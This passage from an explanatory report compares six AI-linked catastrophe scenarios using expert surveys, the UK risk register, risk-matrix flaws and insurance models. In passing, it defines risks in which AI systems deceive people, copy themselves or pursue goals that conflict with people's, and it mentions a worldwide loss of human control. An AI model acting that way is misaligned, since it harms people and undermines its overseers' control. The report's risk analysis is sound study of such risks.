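3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the official range they use, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
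4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The programme would therefore be worth its cost even if future generations didn't count.

The weakest step is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement. The programme would break even with a cut of about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk at about 1.85% per decade, so the programme would have to remove only about a thirtieth of it to break even. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the programme would have to remove about a third, which is much less plausible.

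Their argument for preventing smaller pandemics depends less on guesswork. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. They expect the measures to cost less than that.

Shulman and Thornley also object to basing government policy on the value of all future lives. Such a policy could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept that. In a democracy, this is a strong objection to the policy, but it doesn't show that future people matter less.

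Concern for future generations can still change the ranking. Shulman and Thornley use estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war within a century, but only a 0.1% chance that nuclear war permanently ruins humanity's prospects. For engineered pandemics, the estimated chance of permanent ruin is 3%. Nuclear war is therefore a high priority for someone who wants to save lives now, but it ranks well below engineered pandemics for someone concerned mainly with humanity's long-term survival. The gap would narrow if a nuclear war made other existential catastrophes more likely.

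### Which comparisons depend on ethics?

How a cyberattack ranks against an infrastructure error depends almost entirely on facts, because both can cut off the same services. People with very different moral views should rank them by how likely each is, how long the outage would last and whether an attacker could strike again.

Comparing either of these with a financial crash also depends mostly on facts, though the order can depend on how much money someone treats as equal to one death. An epidemic that killed millions would be worse than most financial crashes on any of the moral views above. Whether to spend more on preventing epidemics than crashes still depends on how likely each is and how much governments can reduce the risk.

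Two people who accept the same evidence could still disagree about whether an engineered epidemic or military escalation ranks higher, because the ranking also depends on ethics. Someone who counts only people alive now would compare expected deaths, while someone who gives great weight to future generations would compare how likely each is to end in extinction or permanent collapse.

Moral assumptions matter most in ranking a seizure of power, because its main harm may be lost freedom. Evidence about death tolls can't determine how many deaths would be as bad as fifty years of dictatorship. But even people who agree on that number would need to know how likely the regime was to fall to rank it.

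## Which rankings exist, and does any order hold up?

Existing rankings compare broad kinds of AI risk, or all the emergencies a country might face, so they don't rank the six reference scenarios. But they supply some of the figures needed to do so, and the differences between the rankings show how much a ranking depends on its method.

### How 272 experts rated 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for their Delphi study. They surveyed the experts three times between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

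For each risk, the experts divided their 100 points among the five levels of harm twice, once for each of two scenarios running to 2030. Companies and governments add no new protections against AI risks in the "business as usual" scenario, and make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks in the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

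MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* turns each set of points into a mean severity by multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results. In one of the paper's examples, a risk has a 20% chance of level 1, 30% of level 2, 30% of level 3, 15% of level 4 and 5% of level 5. Its mean severity is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25, or 2.55. The table shows the five risks with the highest means.

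| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
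| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems can do things such as deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states rush out unsafe systems to stay ahead of their rivals.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. When they assumed mitigations, their mean severity rating fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not specify the mitigations, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another a strict licensing law.

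### Three orders from one panel

The top five mean scores are almost tied. First and fifth place differ by 0.05, which is how much a mean score would rise if the experts moved five of their 100 points up one level.

Ranking by the chance of catastrophe gives a different order, because a risk can have a large chance of catastrophe without a high mean score. Competitive dynamics drops from joint first to fourth among the five. False information falls below at least two risks that are not in the table: misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that conflict with people's (about a 17% chance of catastrophe), and governance failure (about 14%).

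Chance differences in which experts took part could also explain most of the gaps in the catastrophe column. The intervals for the first four risks overlap heavily, and only the gap between false information and the two highest risks looks too wide to explain this way. The intervals measure only how much the average might change with a different group of experts, so if the whole field is too pessimistic or too optimistic, the true figure could lie far outside them.

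Saeri and colleagues got a third order by asking all the experts to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (tied at 21.6%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by mean severity. The experts may have chosen risks outside their own field, or worried about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well.

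So weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and power centralisation stay near the top under all three methods, but their order changes. The study's categories are also too broad to show how the reference scenarios compare. A cyberattack and an engineered epidemic both belong to weapons and cyberattacks, so the study doesn't show which is worse. Power centralisation includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as coups. Competitive dynamics is a cause of disasters rather than a kind of disaster, and could contribute to all six scenarios.

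### Why the experts' figures are so high

According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasting tournaments put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. The Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times as high. Much of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe, which required about 800 million deaths in the tournaments but only a million deaths or a $100 billion loss in the Delphi study. When Saeri and colleagues compared their results with a forecasting question that had lower thresholds, the figures were within a factor of ten of each other.

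The choice of experts probably also raised the figures. Some volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Each expert rated the risks in their own field and may consider those risks unusually serious. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

The format may also have affected the results. An expert with no idea what would happen might give each of the five levels 20 points, and 20% is close to the highest figures in the table. The study also reports means, while the tournament figures are medians. If eight of ten experts give a 2% chance of catastrophe and the other two give 90%, the median is 2% but the mean is 19.6%. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about the catastrophic level.

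The risks also shouldn't be combined as if they were independent, because they overlap and one event could set off several others. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under two headings. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined chance.

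### The UK's National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which came out on July 14, is the public version of an official assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios. Officials place each risk in a risk matrix, a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact.

They assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. As in the Delphi study, the most severe kind of harm determines the impact level. The table gives examples. Its figures for cyberattacks and digital outages come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

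| Emergency | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic from an unknown germ | 5–25% in five years | Catastrophic |
| Failure of the water supply | 5–25% in five years | Catastrophic |
| National power outage | Low; 1–5% in the 2023 edition | Catastrophic |
| Cyberattack on a water company | 5–25% in two years | Moderate: up to 200 deaths |
| Cyberattack on data centres | 5–25% in two years | Moderate: up to 200 deaths |
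| Widespread digital outage | From 1% to more than 25% | Moderate to catastrophic |

The register is more useful for planning than the Delphi study because it describes specific events. A water company can plan more easily for malicious software that shuts off its controls than for "dangerous capabilities". But the register doesn't rank AI, because the government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that is assessed separately. The government does note that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

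The likelihood scale also covers different periods for different risks. The government assesses malicious risks over two years, because threats can change quickly, and other risks over five. A 5–25% chance in two years equals about 12–51% in five, if the rate stays constant. The cyberattack on a water company and the pandemic therefore have the same likelihood level, but the cyberattack is expected to happen about two and a half times as often.

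Positions in the register can change because officials learn more, even if the danger stays the same. In 2026 the government raised its rating for water supply failure to catastrophic after further analysis suggested much greater effects on other services. Official documents can also differ from each other. Le Net (2026) reported in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* that Britain's health security agency put the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic in five years above 25%. That is one likelihood level above the register's figure for an unknown germ, though the two concern different diseases.

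### How a risk matrix can get the order wrong

A matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one even if every estimate in it is right. Suppose one column covers chances of 1–5% and the next covers 5–25%, while one row covers 201 to 1,000 deaths. A flood with a 6% chance of killing 210 people has 12.6 expected deaths. A chemical leak with a 4.9% chance of killing 950 people has 46.6. Both fall in the same row, but the flood is in the higher likelihood column, so the matrix ranks it above the leak, which has almost four times as many expected deaths.

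The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that no choice of boundaries removes this problem. On a chart of probability against deaths, risks with the same expected deaths lie along a curve, but the cells of a matrix have straight edges. A curve that crosses the edge between two cells therefore splits both of them. The matrix will rank a risk below the curve in the higher-rated cell ahead of one above the curve in the lower-rated cell, even though the first has fewer expected deaths.

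Adding rows and columns makes the cells smaller and the errors less serious, but the matrix can do worse than a coin toss if likely events are mild and severe events are rare. In one of Cox's examples, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. A simple matrix rates a risk as medium if either number is above 0.5, and as low otherwise. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is rated medium, with an expected harm (probability times severity) of 0.09, while a risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, with an expected harm of 0.14. Every medium risk here has a lower expected harm than every low one.

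That pattern is common among disasters, where small events usually far outnumber large ones. A matrix can also misrank events in its top row, because that row has no upper limit. The Record reported that the pandemic scenario in the 2023 register involved more than 200,000 British deaths, yet had the same impact level as the failure of the electricity grid. If the top row started at 1,000 deaths, a 6% chance of 1,100 deaths would rank above a 4% chance of 200,000, although the second has about 120 times as many expected deaths.

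Matrices still help officials see which risks to examine first, but deciding how to divide a budget requires the numbers behind each cell.

### Global threats and invented disasters

Congress required the American government to assess six global threats: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) provides that assessment. The law, as quoted by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), covers events that could "significantly harm or set back" human civilisation worldwide, so most blackouts and bank failures would be far too small to count.

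RAND's assessment estimates how likely each threat is and what it would do, but only "where feasible". Its chapter on AI covers AI's possible role in nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, the disruption of society and infrastructure, and a worldwide loss of human control. AI therefore overlaps with other threats on the list. An AI-assisted epidemic, for example, could count under AI or under pandemics, and no one can clearly say which of the two is the greater threat without first deciding where to count it.

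Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to estimate the size of disasters that have never happened. One team would write detailed scenarios. Insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost. Officials would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process as they learned more.

American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to imagine that a car bomb containing radioactive caesium had exploded on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The instructions specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the area of contamination. Each insurer then estimated what it would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

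The underwriters' part of the proposal starts from a standard insurance model:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the number of events in a period, each Z is the loss from one event, and X is the total loss. If underwriters expect one AI-caused grid failure every 50 years with an average loss of $20 billion, the expected loss is $400 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues argue that past events alone give too low an estimate of X, because the record leaves out disasters that haven't happened yet, whether or not anyone has imagined them.

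Detailed scenarios would help most with estimating severity. An underwriter can estimate the damage from a named malicious program in a named water system much better than the damage from "a cyberattack". Probability is harder to estimate this way because any single scenario, such as a bomb on a particular street corner at a particular time, has almost no chance of happening. Underwriters need the combined probability of all similar attacks. Vivid details can also make a story feel more likely even though each one makes it less likely, which is one reason to keep the scenario writers separate from the underwriters. The proposal's advantages were derived from a mathematical model, not observed in a trial, and insurers' methods would be of little use for estimating the harm from a dictatorship.

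### Estimates for the six reference scenarios

The table below gives each scenario's estimated probability and death toll worldwide from 2027 to 2035. An event counts only if it would not have happened, or not on that scale, without AI. It must also kill at least 50 people, do at least $100 billion of damage or, for a seizure of power, take over a country of at least 10 million people. Figures marked "sourced" come from a forecast or a past disaster, and those marked "illustrative" are assumptions made for this example.

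| Scenario | Chance | Average deaths if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 5–20% (illustrative) | 150 (sourced) to 10,000 (illustrative) |
| Infrastructure error | 5–20% (illustrative) | 150 to 3,000 (both sourced) |
| Engineered epidemic | 1% (partly sourced) to 13% (sourced) | 100,000 to 20 million (both sourced) |
| Military escalation | 1–4% (illustrative) | 1,000 to 5 million (illustrative) |
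| Financial crash | 2–10% (illustrative) | 10 to 5,000 (illustrative) |
| Seizure of power | 0.5–4% (illustrative) | 100 to 1 million (illustrative) |

Even the sourced figures are only approximate matches. The death tolls for infrastructure error are close to the estimates for the Iberian blackout and Hurricane Maria, neither of which involved AI. The epidemic's probability is based on forecasts of 0.2% to 1.5% a year for a human-caused epidemic, and its low end assumes that AI would contribute to half of such epidemics. Its death tolls range from the threshold in those forecasts to roughly the lower estimate of excess deaths from COVID-19. For military escalation, the top figure assumes that one in 100 such wars becomes a nuclear war that kills 500 million people.

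Cyberattack and infrastructure error have the highest chances because forecasters in the LEAP survey chose them most often as the likely cause of a major harm event. The low ends of the six ranges add up to 14.5% and the high ends to 71%, so the ranges are compatible with the LEAP experts' rough figure of 31% for any such event by 2035.

The next table ranks the scenarios in four ways, with 1 as the most serious. The chances and expected deaths in brackets are geometric means (the square root of the product of each range's low and high figures), which suit ranges whose ends differ by a factor of ten or more. The last two columns are judgements.

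| Scenario | Chance | Expected deaths | Worst case | Difficulty of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 1= (10%) | 4 (120) | 4 | 5 |
| Infrastructure error | 1= (10%) | 5 (67) | 5 | 6 |
| Financial crash | 3 (4.5%) | 6 (10) | 6 | 4 |
| Engineered epidemic | 4 (3.6%) | 1 (51,000) | 1= | 2 |
| Military escalation | 5 (2%) | 2 (1,400) | 3 | 3 |
| Seizure of power | 6 (1.4%) | 3 (140) | 1= | 1 |

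The epidemic and the seizure of power tie for the most severe worst case because either could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Military escalation could too, but in the estimates Shulman and Thornley used, that chance is far lower for nuclear war than for engineered pandemics. A seizure of power is the hardest to reverse because the new rulers would try to stay in power. A crash is harder to reverse than most blackouts because lost jobs and businesses can take years to return.

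### Which pairs keep their order?

The six scenarios make 15 pairs, and only two of these keep their order under all four methods.

A cyberattack comes above or level with an infrastructure error in every ranking, mainly because an attacker can choose the worst moment and destroy equipment. The order by expected deaths would reverse if AI errors were nearly twice as likely as AI-assisted attacks. The British government's figure for attacks on water companies is evidence against that, since a 5% chance every two years is about 21% over nine years in one country alone. But that figure includes attacks without AI, and many of them might kill fewer than 50 people.

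An engineered epidemic also ranks above military escalation by all four methods, but this order is less certain. Military escalation would have more expected deaths if more than about one in 200 AI-started wars became a nuclear war that killed 500 million people, and nobody can rule that out. The order by likelihood could also be reversed, because the true likelihood might be 1% for an epidemic and 4% for military escalation.

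Nine other pairs change order between rankings because cyberattacks, infrastructure errors and crashes are more likely, while epidemics, wars and seizures of power do more harm when they happen. For example, an infrastructure error is almost three times as likely as an engineered epidemic, but the epidemic has about 760 times as many expected deaths. Here the ranking method matters much more than the estimates. Even the lowest estimates for the epidemic give 1,000 expected deaths, while the highest for an infrastructure error give 600.

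A financial crash ranks below cyberattacks and infrastructure errors by likelihood, expected deaths and worst case, but above them by how hard it would be to reverse. Counting money would also move it up. A $1 trillion crash would be equivalent to about 70,000 deaths at the American government's value of $14.2 million per death, or about 3,100 expected deaths given the 4.5% chance of a crash. A blackout or cyberattack that cost $10 billion would add only about 70 expected deaths to either scenario's total.

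In the last two pairs, whether a seizure of power ranks above an epidemic or military escalation depends on how bad it is to lose political freedom. With the middle figures, a seizure of power would rank above military escalation if it were as bad as about 100,000 deaths, and above an epidemic if it were as bad as 3.6 million. On the earlier scale, a ten-year dictatorship over 50 million people was as bad as 125,000 to 2.5 million deaths, depending on how harsh it was. It would therefore rank above military escalation but below an epidemic. The harshest version would rank above both if it lasted 15 years.

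The estimated chance of a seizure of power matters just as much. If the Delphi experts' 18% for catastrophic power centralisation were the right figure, this scenario would move from last to first by likelihood and from third to second by expected deaths. That 18% is almost certainly too high for this purpose, because it also covers economic inequality and losses above $100 billion. But the 1.4% in the table is an assumption, and none of the sources above gives a direct forecast for an AI-assisted coup.
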